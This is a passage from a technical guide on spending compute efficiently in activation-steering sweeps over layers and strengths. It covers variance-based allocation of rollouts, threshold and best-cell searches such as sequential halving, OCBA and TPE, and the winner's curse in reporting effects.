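The requirement is looser if the team already knows the proxy's average, because it then needs to measure the proxy only where it measures the outcome. At a correlation of 0.5, the proxy is worth measuring as long as it takes less than a third as much compute as the outcome.

For scores on finished responses, the calculation differs slightly because both scorers need the same rollout. Suppose the keyword rule costs nothing and has a correlation of 0.8 with the careful score. If a careful score costs as much as generating the response, carefully scoring only a sample of the responses saves about 2% of the budget at the same precision. If a careful score costs ten times as much as generating the response, as it easily might with a human reader, the saving is 34%.

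Proxies that depend only on the prompt help much less. In the design with one steered rollout and six baseline rollouts per prompt, the difference measured on each prompt has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from real differences in the effect between prompts. The rest comes from randomness in sampling the responses, which a gradient or a next-token probability can't predict. So even a perfect prediction of every prompt's effect would remove only a sixth of the variance, lowering the standard error from 2.4 points to 2.2.

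The first tokens of a response can predict the outcome better because they already reflect some of the randomness in sampling. Suppose generating and checking them takes an eightieth of the compute needed to generate and judge a complete response, and the result of the check has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. The team could then reach the same precision with about 15% less compute. However, to save that much, it would have to start responses to about five times as many prompts as it finished, so this method only suits a team with many prompts.

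### Correcting gradient estimates with exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, apply a related idea to individual components. They calculate gradient estimates for all the neurons in a layer and then patch 256 of them exactly. Some of the 256 are a representative sample, drawn equally from eight groups ranked by estimated effect. They use the median error in this sample to correct the estimates for every neuron they didn't patch. The rest of the 256 are the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

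The gain depends on the sample being representative. Taking the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on one task. Large estimates tend to have unusual errors, which don't predict the errors in the rest well. A steering team would make the same mistake if it ran full rollouts only in the most promising cells and used them to calibrate its proxy everywhere else.

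This correction shifts the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by the same amount, which makes most of them more accurate and some less accurate. Unlike the adjusted average, it doesn't make each estimate unbiased.

They also corrected averages over many prompts by measuring each attention head's typical error on one set of prompts and subtracting it on another. This reduced the average error for factual recall by 75% to 79%. On another task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models, probably because the exact measurements were again skewed towards heads with large estimates. Where the correction helped, it was projected to save compute only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, directly patching the components with the largest estimates was better.

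## Giving more rollouts to the noisier cells

So far, every steered cell has received the same number of rollouts. An equal split isn't always best for a team that wants to map all 60 cells, because some cells are noisier than others. Cells where the model almost never agrees with the user need far fewer rollouts to reach the same precision than cells where it agrees half the time.

### The best shares for known variances

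Suppose a cell gets n rollouts, each on a different prompt, and a single outcome there has standard deviation σ. The estimated rate then has variance σ²/n. The team has N rollouts in total and wants to minimize the sum of these variances over all cells.

One more rollout in a cell lowers its variance by

σ²/n − σ²/(n + 1) = σ²/(n(n + 1))

which is about σ²/n². If this gain is larger in one cell than in another, moving a rollout there reduces the sum. The team can keep improving the division until the gain is equal everywhere, which happens when σ/n is equal everywhere:

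rollouts in a cell = N × σ / (sum of σ over all cells)

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934 for sample surveys. The team doesn't have to fix N in advance. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that giving each new rollout to the cell with the largest σ²/(n(n + 1)) produces the best whole-number division at every budget. The earlier rule for the size of the baseline comes from the same reasoning, except that the baseline's variance counts once for every steered cell.

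A team that can't accept a poor estimate in any cell may prefer equal standard errors. This requires σ²/n to be the same in every cell, so each cell gets rollouts in proportion to its variance instead of its standard deviation.

Some rollouts can also take more compute than others. For example, strong steering may make the model repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. If a rollout takes c units of compute, the gain per unit is about σ²/(cn²), and the best number of rollouts is proportional to σ/√c. A cell whose responses take four times as much compute should therefore get half as many rollouts as an equally noisy cell with ordinary responses.

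Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, derive a formula that covers both goals:

share of the budget ∝ (cost × variance)^(p/(p + 2))

The parameter p sets how heavily large errors count. At p = 2, the formula minimizes the sum of squared errors, which gives Neyman allocation adjusted for the compute each rollout takes. As p approaches infinity, only the largest error matters, and the standard errors become equal.

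### How much unequal shares gain

In another invented example, a team has 6,000 rollouts to divide among 60 cells, with one rollout per prompt in each cell. The true rate is 0.02 in 40 cells and 0.5 in the other 20, so the per-rollout standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5.

| Division | Rollouts per cell (rate 0.02 / rate 0.5) | Standard error in points (rate 0.02 / rate 0.5) | Root-mean-square error over all cells |
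|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 / 100 | 1.4 / 5.0 | 3.1 points |
| In proportion to standard deviation | 54 / 192 | 1.9 / 3.6 | 2.6 points |
| In proportion to variance | 20 / 259 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 points |

Neyman allocation reduces the error by only about a sixth, even though the variance in the noisy cells is almost 13 times that in the quiet ones. With equal shares, reaching the same error would take about 43% more rollouts.

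Sampling in proportion to variance gives the same overall error as equal shares, whatever the variances are, because it only moves error from the noisy cells to the less noisy ones. But it greatly reduces the error in the worst cell. Equal shares would need 2.6 times as many rollouts to bring every standard error down to 3.1 points.

Most sweeps have less to gain than this example. The summed variance under Neyman allocation, as a fraction of the sum under equal shares, is

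(average σ)² / (average σ²)

which is close to 1 unless the standard deviations differ a lot. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is 0.40 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.50 at a rate of 0.5, so cells in that range need almost the same number of rollouts. In the earlier table of four layers and five strengths, where the rates run from 0 to 0.35, Neyman allocation would lower the root-mean-square error by only about 5%.

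Field experiments show the same pattern. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) simulated seven two-condition comparisons using data from three published experiments. Splitting the sample equally increased the variance by at most 0.84% over the best split.

Unequal shares also make it harder to use the same prompts in every cell. The team should put its prompts in a random order and run each cell on the list from the top, so that any two cells share as many prompts as possible. It should run the baseline on the whole list.

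If the map shows effects instead of rates, σ is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences from the baseline. This makes the best shares more equal. With six baseline rollouts per prompt, the differences in an effective cell have a variance of 0.24. In a cell where the steered model never shows the behaviour, the baseline still varies between prompts, so the differences have a variance of 0.06. The effective cell should get only twice as many rollouts as this one.

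### Learning the variances during the sweep

The team doesn't know the variances when it starts, so the simplest solution is to work in two stages. It first runs the same small number of rollouts in every cell to estimate each cell's standard deviation, then uses those estimates to divide the remaining rollouts by Neyman allocation. The earlier pilot of six cells isn't enough for this, because every cell needs its own estimate.

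Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, work out when such a rule beats equal shares. Their exact condition assumes normally distributed outcomes and a particular way of combining the two stages. With the standard deviations in the example above, five first-stage rollouts per cell would be enough. If half the cells had a rate of 0.2 and the other half 0.5, the first stage would need about 120 rollouts per cell, more than the 100 the whole budget allows.

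Even five rollouts are too few for yes-or-no outcomes, since about 90% of the cells with a "yes" rate of 0.02 would show no "yes" in five rollouts.

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for two conditions. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 50 in total, the allocation estimated from the pilot does worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the standard deviations is between 0.81 and 1.23. Rates of 0.20 and 0.35 fall in this range, since their standard deviations have a ratio of 0.84. Cai and Rafi also warn against the method when outcomes have heavy tails, because a small pilot then estimates the variance badly. Rare behaviours cause the same problem, since almost all of the variance comes from a few "yes" outcomes that the pilot may miss.

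The other approach updates the estimates after every rollout. To keep the standard errors about equal, the team always samples the cell with the largest value of

upper estimate of the variance / number of rollouts so far

The upper estimate is high when a cell has few rollouts, so the rule samples those cells again. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this use of upper estimates to measure several averages equally well.

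*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* applies the rule to repeated verdicts from one judge. In theory, the method's largest error shrinks as fast as it would if the variances were known, apart from logarithmic factors. The experiments were simulations using 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small models had rated every response 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulations drew verdicts from those ratings.

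When GPT-4.1 nano judged helpfulness, the rule's largest error after 50,000 verdicts was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for equal shares. Equal shares still had an error of 0.29 after 100,000 verdicts, so the rule needed about half as many verdicts to reach a similar error. This was true in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, the rule's error at 50,000 verdicts was 6% to 22% higher than that of equal shares at 100,000.

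These savings are much larger than the gain in the 60-cell example, partly because they concern the largest error rather than the average. They also depended on a well-chosen first stage of about 20 verdicts per response. With about 11 verdicts per response, the error levelled off, and by 50,000 verdicts the advantage over equal shares had almost disappeared.

Lee and colleagues extend the problem to several judges with different prices. Their two-stage method adds a safety margin to every estimated standard deviation, then calculates the final scores from second-stage verdicts only, so that chance results in the first stage can't bias them. For large budgets, its error bound matches the one for known variances, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations with ten artificial judges and with three real ones on HelpSteer2,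 the method had clearly smaller errors than equal shares.

However, the margin the proof requires is very cautious. For 60 cells, one judge, scores between 0 and 1, 50 first-stage rollouts per cell and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.59, which is more than the largest possible standard deviation. With this margin, the noisy cells in the example above would get only 1.5 times as many rollouts as the quiet ones, instead of 3.6 times. A version without the margin did as well or better in the experiments, although its guarantee doesn't cover scores with fixed limits.

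Lee and colleagues show that each item should go to a single judge, the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. But they assume that all judges are right on average and differ only in noise. Real judges also differ in leniency, so a team running a steering sweep should still rotate judges within every cell.

### When a pilot sees no successes

Estimated variances are most dangerous when every pilot outcome in a cell is the same. The estimated variance is then zero, and Neyman allocation gives the cell no more rollouts. Yamin gives the probability of this for a true rate q and m pilot rollouts:

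q^m + (1 − q)^m

A cell with a true rate of 0.10 has a 12% chance of producing no positive results in 20 rollouts. The map would then show a rate of 0 with a standard error of 0, which is 10 percentage points too low. At a true rate of 0.02, the chance is 67%, but the mistake matters less because the map is off by only 2 percentage points.

Giving a group too few rollouts matters much more when the goal is an average and that group is a large part of the population. Morikawa and colleagues tested this with five groups whose error rates ranged from 0.02 to 0.35, where half of the population belonged to the group with the lowest rate. A two-stage rule that based its division on a tiny pilot had 4 to 38 times the squared error of the best division, depending on the budget. A rule that kept updating the estimates but always treated them as correct had 5 to 79 times the error, while equal shares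 had only 1.4 to 1.5 times.

A larger budget doesn't fix this problem. In a test with real comments and a text classifier, the two-stage rule's squared error was 1.3 times that of the best division with 100 labels and nearly 16 times with 2,000. The groups that received too few labels stayed badly estimated, while the best division's estimates kept improving.

This may also be why *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* did badly with a short first stage. Its upper estimate is the estimated variance times a factor. If the first 11 verdicts on a response agree, both are zero, and the rule never samples that response again.

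The simplest remedy is a smoothed estimate. The team adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to each cell before calculating the variance:

smoothed rate = (number of "yes" + 1) / (m + 2)

For a cell with no "yes" in 20 rollouts, this gives an estimate of 1/22, or 0.045, and a standard deviation of 0.21. In the 60-cell example, it would get about 65 rollouts in total, slightly more than the best number. If the first-stage rollouts count towards the final estimates, the root-mean-square error over all cells would be about 2.7 points, so smoothing keeps most of the gain.

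Giving each cell a minimum number of rollouts, such as half its equal share, adds further protection. In this example the minimum is 50, which doesn't affect the best allocation because each quiet cell already gets 54.

Yamin objects to a fixed minimum because a high one wastes rollouts when a large pilot has shown that a cell has little noise, and a low one gives little protection after a small pilot. Yamin instead proposes calculating a confidence interval for each cell's standard deviation and using the midpoint in Neyman's formula. With no "yes" in 20 rollouts, a 95% interval for the rate runs from 0 to 0.17, so the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0 to 0.37. Its midpoint, 0.19, is close to the smoothed value. Yamin derives the midpoint rule for two conditions, and larger designs need a numerical calculation, so smoothing with a minimum share seems good enough for most sweeps.

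Morikawa and colleagues avoid the problem by adding randomness. Before each observation, their method draws a plausible variance for every group, then samples the group where the drawn variance implies the largest gain. A group with few observations sometimes gets a high draw, so the method samples it again. In the test with five groups, the squared error was at most 1.14 times that of the best division.

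### Sampling near a threshold

Sometimes the team only needs to know which cells have an effect above some threshold. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares this to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, and the search for the cells with the largest effects to a contest. In this case, the number of rollouts a cell needs depends on its distance from the threshold as well as its noise, so a cell far above or below the threshold needs few, even if it is noisy.

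In the earlier example, layer 20 has 2,000 rollouts and true agreement rates of 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.21 at strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The team wants to know which strengths raise agreement by at least 0.10. If it already knows that the baseline rate is 0.20, the threshold is 0.30. With 400 independent rollouts per strength, the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold about 9% of the time at strength 2 and 10% at strength 8, but almost never at strengths 1 and 16. On average, the team misclassifies 0.21 strengths per experiment. Moving 250 rollouts from strength 1 to strength 2, and another 250 from strength 16 to strength 8, lowers that average to 0.12.

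The team can approximate this division without knowing the true rates. After a first stage in every cell, it keeps sampling the cell with the smallest value of

|estimated rate − threshold| × √n / σ

which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and the threshold. A smoothed estimate of σ again protects cells with no "yes". Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, developed a method for the closely related goal of minimising the expected number of misclassified cells. It doesn't require the team to know its total budget in advance.

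A cell whose rate is almost exactly at the threshold can use up the whole budget. If the threshold is 0.30 and the cell's rate is 0.31, it takes about 8,600 rollouts for the difference to equal two standard errors. The team should therefore set a tolerance, say 2 percentage points, and stop sampling a cell once the estimate is precise enough to show that its rate is within that distance of the threshold.

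Knowing the shape of the curve can save more rollouts. *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems* (2021) studies how to classify cells when their averages follow a known pattern, and *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) covers how to find the first setting that reaches the threshold when the averages rise in order. If agreement rises steadily with strength and is clearly below the threshold at strength 1 and clearly above it at strength 4, only the strengths in between need more rollouts. At layer 20, though, the rate crosses 0.30 between strengths 2 and 4 and again between 8 and 16, so the team would have to find each crossing separately.

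## Searching for the best cell in stages

A team that only needs to find the best of its 60 cells can save much more compute than one that wants to map or classify them all. It can run a few rollouts in every cell, drop the cells with poor results and use the remaining compute on the others.

### What makes the best cell hard to find

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Each cell corresponds to one arm that a gambler could pull.

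Suppose the true rates of two cells differ by Δ, and a single outcome has variance σ². With n rollouts in each cell, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For the gap to equal two standard errors, each cell needs

n = 8σ²/Δ²

With a variance of 0.23, that is 184 rollouts per cell for a gap of 0.10, 736 for 0.05 and 4,600 for 0.02.

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, extend this to many cells. They measure a search's difficulty by summing 1/Δ² over the cells, where Δ is a cell's gap to the best one or, for the best cell, its gap to the runner-up. The number of rollouts needed for a reasonable chance of success is proportional to this sum, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of cells. If rollouts are divided equally, the smallest gap is the only one that matters, because every cell gets as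 many rollouts as the closest rival needs.

In an invented example, one cell has a true rate of 0.35, four have 0.30, fifteen have 0.25, and the other forty have 0.20, the same as the baseline. The sum is then about 5,300, compared with 60 × 400 = 24,000 if all 60 cells had the smallest gap. A method that adapts to the results could need less than a quarter of the rollouts, because it runs few on each of the forty cells that match the baseline. Moss, Moore and colleagues (2019) use such methods in *FIESTA* to choose between language-processing models, and note that the savings are largest when only a few candidates come close to the best.

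### Sequential halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a simple method called sequential halving. The team splits its budget about equally between rounds. In each round it gives all the remaining cells the same number of rollouts, then keeps the better half. Starting from 60 cells, it takes six rounds to get down to one:

| Round | Cells | New rollouts per cell | Rollouts in the round | Total so far per remaining cell |
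|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 16 | 960 | 16 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 990 | 49 |
| 3 | 15 | 66 | 990 | 115 |
| 4 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 240 |
| 5 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 490 |
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 990 |

The total is 5,940 rollouts, enough for 99 in every cell. A rough calculation, using the invented rates and assuming independent rollouts, gives an equal split a 47% chance of picking the best cell. Sequential halving picks it more than three quarters of the time. An equal split with the original 400 rollouts per cell would pick it about 82% of the time, but would use four times as much compute.

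More than half of the failures happen in the first round. With only 16 rollouts, the best cell's measured rate has a standard error of 12 points, so the cell lands in the bottom half about 13% of the time. The team can reduce that risk by running the same prompts in every remaining cell or by giving the first round a larger share of the budget.

The team has to decide whether to rank the cells on all their rollouts or only on those from the current round. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes a version that uses only the current round. With that version, the last comparison would use 500 rollouts per cell instead of 990. The variant of sequential halving in *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) uses all the data and can choose a dropped cell at the end if its score is still the highest. Using all the rollouts seems better for a steering team, since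 each one takes so much compute.

Other elimination schemes would also work, such as that of Audibert and colleagues, which drops one cell at a time and would take 59 rounds here. The choice probably isn't worth much deliberation, because no scheme is best in every situation. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves this even for two cells with yes-or-no outcomes. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) shows that any fixed-budget method does worse on some problems than it could if it knew the gaps in advance, and that this disadvantage grows with the logarithm of the number of cells.

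In a search over individual neurons, there may be more candidates than runs in the compute budget, so the budget doesn't cover even the first round of sequential halving, which tests every candidate. For this case, Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, run sequential halving on random subsets of the candidates and gradually make the subsets larger. This works if good candidates are common enough for a subset to contain one.

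### Letting the results set the shares

Sequential halving gives every cell in a round the same budget, even if one is clearly about to be dropped. Optimal computing budget allocation, or OCBA, adjusts each cell's share separately. Engineers developed it for choosing between simulated designs, such as ways of routing air traffic. In *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation (OCBA) for Efficient Simulation-based Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Chen reports tests in which OCBA needed a tenth of the usual simulation effort.

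The rule has two parts. If cell i has standard deviation σᵢ and gap Δᵢ, and b is the best cell, then

rollouts in a weaker cell: nᵢ ∝ σᵢ²/Δᵢ²

rollouts in the best cell: n_b = σ_b × √(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²)

A close rival gets many rollouts and a distant one gets few. The best cell gets the most, because every comparison involves it. For the invented rates and a budget of 5,940, the rule gives:

| True rate | Number of cells | Equal shares | OCBA |
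|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 99 | 1,077 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 99 | 453 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 99 | 101 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 99 | 38 |

A team that knew these shares in advance and ran them in one go would still pick the best cell only about 52% of the time, hardly more than with equal shares. With forty cells at 38 rollouts each, one of them often scores highest by chance. The formula is optimal only for very large budgets, where such flukes almost disappear. For this reason, *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) derives shares that depend on the size of the budget.

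The team doesn't know the gaps in advance, so it has to work in steps. It runs a few rollouts in every cell, estimates the gaps and variances, adds a small batch according to the formula, and repeats. This works much better than the one-off calculation suggests, because a useless cell that looks good by luck appears to have a small gap, so it gets more rollouts and its estimated score drops. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) also found in experiments that simple adaptive rules can do substantially better than the theoretically optimal shares.

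If the best cell is unlucky at first, the mistake is harder to correct, because the cell's estimated gap is large and it gets few further rollouts. Audibert and colleagues describe the same danger for a method that estimates the difficulty as it goes. The first batch should therefore not be too small.

Moss and colleagues recommend a different method, top-two Thompson sampling, for people who want a set level of confidence instead of a set budget. After each result, it updates the probability that each candidate is the best. It then draws two different candidates according to those probabilities and runs one of them at random. Drawing only one would put nearly all the later runs into the leading candidate, even though the remaining doubt is mostly about the others. The search stops when one candidate's probability passes a threshold such as 99%.

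Similar rules can choose between ablations. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes parts of the code of cell-biology models and measures the change in performance. The agent scores each experiment by the size of the change minus a penalty for GPU time, then favours kinds of ablation that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. It recovered the critical components with 93.3% accuracy. Subtracting a penalty for compute would also make sense when ablating attention heads, although that isn't the same as removing a module from a program.

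### Predicting the cells nobody has run

These methods treat the cells as unrelated, so they don't use a good result at layer 20 to predict the result at layer 21. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict the score of every untried cell. This helps most when there are too many cells to run each one even once.

The usual model for the predictions is a Gaussian process. It gives every setting a predicted score and an uncertainty. Measured settings nearby have the most influence on the prediction, and the uncertainty grows with distance from them. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly the influence fades. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, use a common one, the Matérn-5/2 kernel, which gives two settings the correlation

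(1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) × e^(−√5·r)

where r is the distance between them divided by a length scale that the software fits to the data. At half the length scale the correlation is 0.83, and at twice the length scale it is 0.14.

To choose the next setting, the software calculates the expected improvement over f, the best score so far. With a predicted score μ and uncertainty s, this is

expected improvement = (μ − f) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (μ − f)/s

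Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best measured rate so far is 0.33. One untried cell has a predicted rate of 0.32 with an uncertainty of only 0.01, because the team has measured all its neighbours. Another has a predicted rate of 0.28 with an uncertainty of 0.08. The expected improvements are 0.0008 and 0.013, so the software tries the second cell, which probably won't beat the best measured rate but could exceed it by a lot.

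The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which settings tend to go with good scores, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the score from the setting. TPE splits the completed trials into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest, and estimates how the settings are distributed in each. It then tries a setting that is much more common in the best-scoring group than in the other.

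Suppose a team has run 20 trials and counts the top five as good. If three of those five used layers 28 to 32, but only two of the other 15 did, these layers are (3/5)/(2/15) = 4.5 times as common among the good trials as among the rest, and TPE will tend to sample them again. The simplest version makes this comparison separately for layer and for strength, so it may be slow to detect that the best strength depends on the layer, as in the earlier table, where the peak moved from strength 1 at layer 8 to strength 4 at layer 20.

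### A search over layers and strengths

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used TPE to find the best layer and strength for 20 concepts, including sycophancy, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each search had 50 trials over all layers and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, and they repeated it with three random seeds. Llama's 80 layers give 720 combinations, so 50 trials cover at most 7% of them.

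In each trial, the steered model answered the same 100 questions with greedy decoding and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. A judge, Gemma 3 12B, gave every answer a concept score and a coherence score from 0 to 100. The setting's utility was the average of the two scores over all answers.

They then tested whether limiting the search to promising layers makes it faster. To choose these layers, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences at each layer between activations with and without the concept. A layer's alignment is the average cosine similarity between these differences. It would be 1 if they all pointed in the same direction and about 0 if their directions were unrelated. They measured alignment at the last token of the prompt, although the steering vectors came from averages over the response. Like the measures Hundia and colleagues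 used to rank layers, alignment requires no steered runs.

Restricting TPE to the 15 best-aligned layers reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2. The final utility differed by only 0.16 points on average, and it improved in 58% of runs. Llama, which has the most layers, gained the most. Its searches needed 42.7% fewer trials, and their final utility rose by 0.8 points on average.

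"Best" means the best utility found in the same search, so the two kinds of search had slightly different targets. Reaching 95% of the best utility is also easier than it sounds, because an unsteered answer that is perfectly coherent and shows no trace of the concept already has a utility of 50. If the best setting scores 85, then 95% of that is about 81, which is 88% of the possible gain over the unsteered answer.

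A team also can't stop when a search reaches 95% of the best result, because it learns what the best result was only at the end. To save compute, it has to set a lower number of trials in advance. But the number needed varied a lot between searches, with a standard deviation of 10.7 trials without the restriction and 8.0 with it, so many searches needed far more trials than the average.

Restricting the search to the 15 best-aligned layers noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 pairs of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these pairs, alignment at the end of the prompt varied across layers very differently from alignment during the response. In the clearest case, the Golden Gate concept on Gemma 2 2B, unrestricted searches found the best settings at layers 24 and 25. Neither layer was among the 15 best-aligned, so the restricted search settled on layer 13 or 20 and scored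 about 9 points lower.

Robertson and colleagues suggest checking the correlation between the two profiles before the search and, if it is below 0.2, searching the top 15 layers from both, which usually makes 20 to 25 layers. This reduced the number of failures from eight to four. The correlation was below 0.2 for 21 of the 60 pairs. The wider search made little difference for most of them, but a few extra layers are worth searching to avoid a loss of 9 points.

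They also compared TPE with a grid on Gemma 3 27B. The grid tested every fifth layer at strengths 1, 2 and 3, and TPE overtook it after about 15 trials on average. Part of that advantage probably comes from the range of strengths, because for 8 of the 20 concepts the best strength they found was above 3, the grid's maximum. A grid with fewer layers and a wider range of strengths might have done better.

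Every trial in these searches used 100 answers, whether the setting produced gibberish or turned out to be the best, so each search of 50 trials used 5,000. If 30 of those trials were bad enough to recognise after 20 answers, stopping them there would save 2,400 answers, almost half of the total. The team could use these to test the leading settings further, where more precision would help. People who tune the training settings of machine-learning models already use sequential halving in this way, and there seems to be no reason a steering team couldn't combine it with TPE.

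### A search over mixtures of vectors

A search becomes more useful as the number of settings grows. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han and colleagues steered with a mixture of five vectors and searched for the best weight for each. For reasoning tasks, the vectors represented the Big Five personality traits. For safety tasks, they represented fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. The weights ranged from −2 to 2, and a grid with only five values per weight would have 3,125 combinations.

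Their search used 400 queries. The first 50 were spread evenly over the whole range, and a Gaussian process with expected improvement chose the other 350. Each query scored one mixture on 12 examples, using the probability of the correct answer. If each example takes one forward pass, the search takes about 4,800 forward passes, which is very little compute compared with a search that has to generate and judge long responses.

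With 400 mixtures and 12 examples, some mixture is bound to do well by luck. Han and colleagues tried to limit this with an objective that penalized new errors more heavily than it rewarded corrections. The 12 examples were balanced between ones the unsteered model got right and ones it got wrong. Where the model had been wrong, a mixture earned points for raising the log-probability of the correct answer, typically 1 to 3 points for an example it fixed. It lost 20 points for turning a right answer wrong and 10 for clearly reducing the model's confidence in a right answer. A mixture that fixed three errors and broke one correct answer would therefore usually score below zero.

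On new questions, the chosen mixtures improved performance by 8.2% on average over nine tasks and three models. The largest gain for Llama 3.1 8B was in predicting the output of Python code, where accuracy rose from 59.1% to 72.3%, compared with 67.0% for the best single vector. However, the single-vector method tried only 20 settings (four strengths for each of the five vectors) on the same examples, while the mixture search tried 20 times as many. It's therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from mixing the vectors and how much from the larger search.

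### When an adaptive search gains little

Separating near-ties uses many rollouts for almost no benefit. The true rates of strengths 4 and 8 at layer 20 differ by only 2 percentage points. If both reach the end of sequential halving with 990 rollouts each, the worse one wins about one time in six. Separating them reliably would take thousands more rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues therefore ask how likely the method is to return a cell within some tolerance of the best. They rank the cells from best to worst and compute i/Δᵢ² for each, where Δᵢ is the gap of the cell in position i. Apart from logarithmic factors, the budget has to be about as large as the highest ratio among the cells outside the tolerance. If the four runners-up in the example with 60 cells had rates of 0.34 instead of 0.30, the highest ratio for finding the very best cell would be 5/0.01² = 50,000. With a tolerance of 0.02,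 the runners-up are excluded, and the highest ratio falls to 60/0.15², or about 2,700. Once the budget exceeds that minimum, having five good cells instead of one makes failure even less likely. Sequential halving doesn't use the tolerance, so the team can run it as usual and claim only that the winner is likely to be within the tolerance of the best.

A crude ranking sometimes finds a setting that is about as good as any. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) found that picking the three layers with the strongest individual effects and steering them together worked nearly as well as trying every set of three. A previous sweep can also remove much of the need for a search. Herbster and colleagues reused one range of strengths for three harmful system prompts without adjusting it, although they needed a new sweep of layers for each model.

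An adaptive search is also harder to run in parallel, because each choice of setting depends on the previous result. At the speed that Robertson and colleagues reported, 50 trials in a row take about four hours. A team with ten machines could run ten trials at a time, but it would have to choose each set of ten before seeing any of their results. OCBA has the same problem, and *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (2022) warns that large batches can lead to a poor division of the budget. Sequential halving is much easier to run in parallel, because it needs only six decisions and the thousand or so rollouts between one decision and the next can all run at once. This is a good reason to prefer it for 60 cells, where 50 trials of TPE wouldn't save much anyway.

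The judge can cause more serious problems. Random noise in its verdicts only adds variance, but a search selects for high scores, so it tends to find settings where the judge is too generous. If the judge mistakes long answers for agreement, a map that gives every cell an equal share of rollouts will be wrong in some cells, but a search will concentrate its rollouts on those cells and may well return one of them as the best.

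Reasonable judges can disagree about which cell is best. Robertson and colleagues had three judges score the same answers from the grid on Gemma 3 27B. All three chose the same best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts, and for four concepts each chose a different one. The chosen settings had similar utilities, so most of these disagreements look like near-ties. A team can check its choice by having a second judge score the last four or so cells and by reading some of the responses from those cells. It should also measure the winner on new prompts, because a search favours cells that scored well by chance on the old ones. For example, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) chose steering settings on 132 scenarios and kept another 132 for the final evaluation.

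A search gives a poor map of how the effect varies across the cells. After sequential halving, 30 of the 60 cells have only 16 rollouts each, so their rates have standard errors of around 10 points. These rates also tend to be too low, because bad luck is one of the reasons the cells were dropped. They would therefore be little help in finding the depth at which the vector starts to work. A team that wants both a map and the best cell could split the original 24,000 rollouts by giving 300 to every cell and then 1,200 more to each of the best five. At a rate of 0.35, the map would have a standard error of 2.8 points instead of the planned 2.4, and the leading cells would have 1,500 rollouts each.

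## Reporting effects honestly after a search

A team that reports the effect measured in the best cell of its search will probably overstate the true effect, because it chose that cell for its high measurement, and part of that is usually luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How large the winner's curse is

Suppose all 60 cells have the same true effect, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The largest of 60 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best cell's estimate will on average be nearly 7 points too high. If the vector did nothing in any cell, the team would typically report an effect of about 7 points, with an ordinary 95% interval from about 1 to 12.

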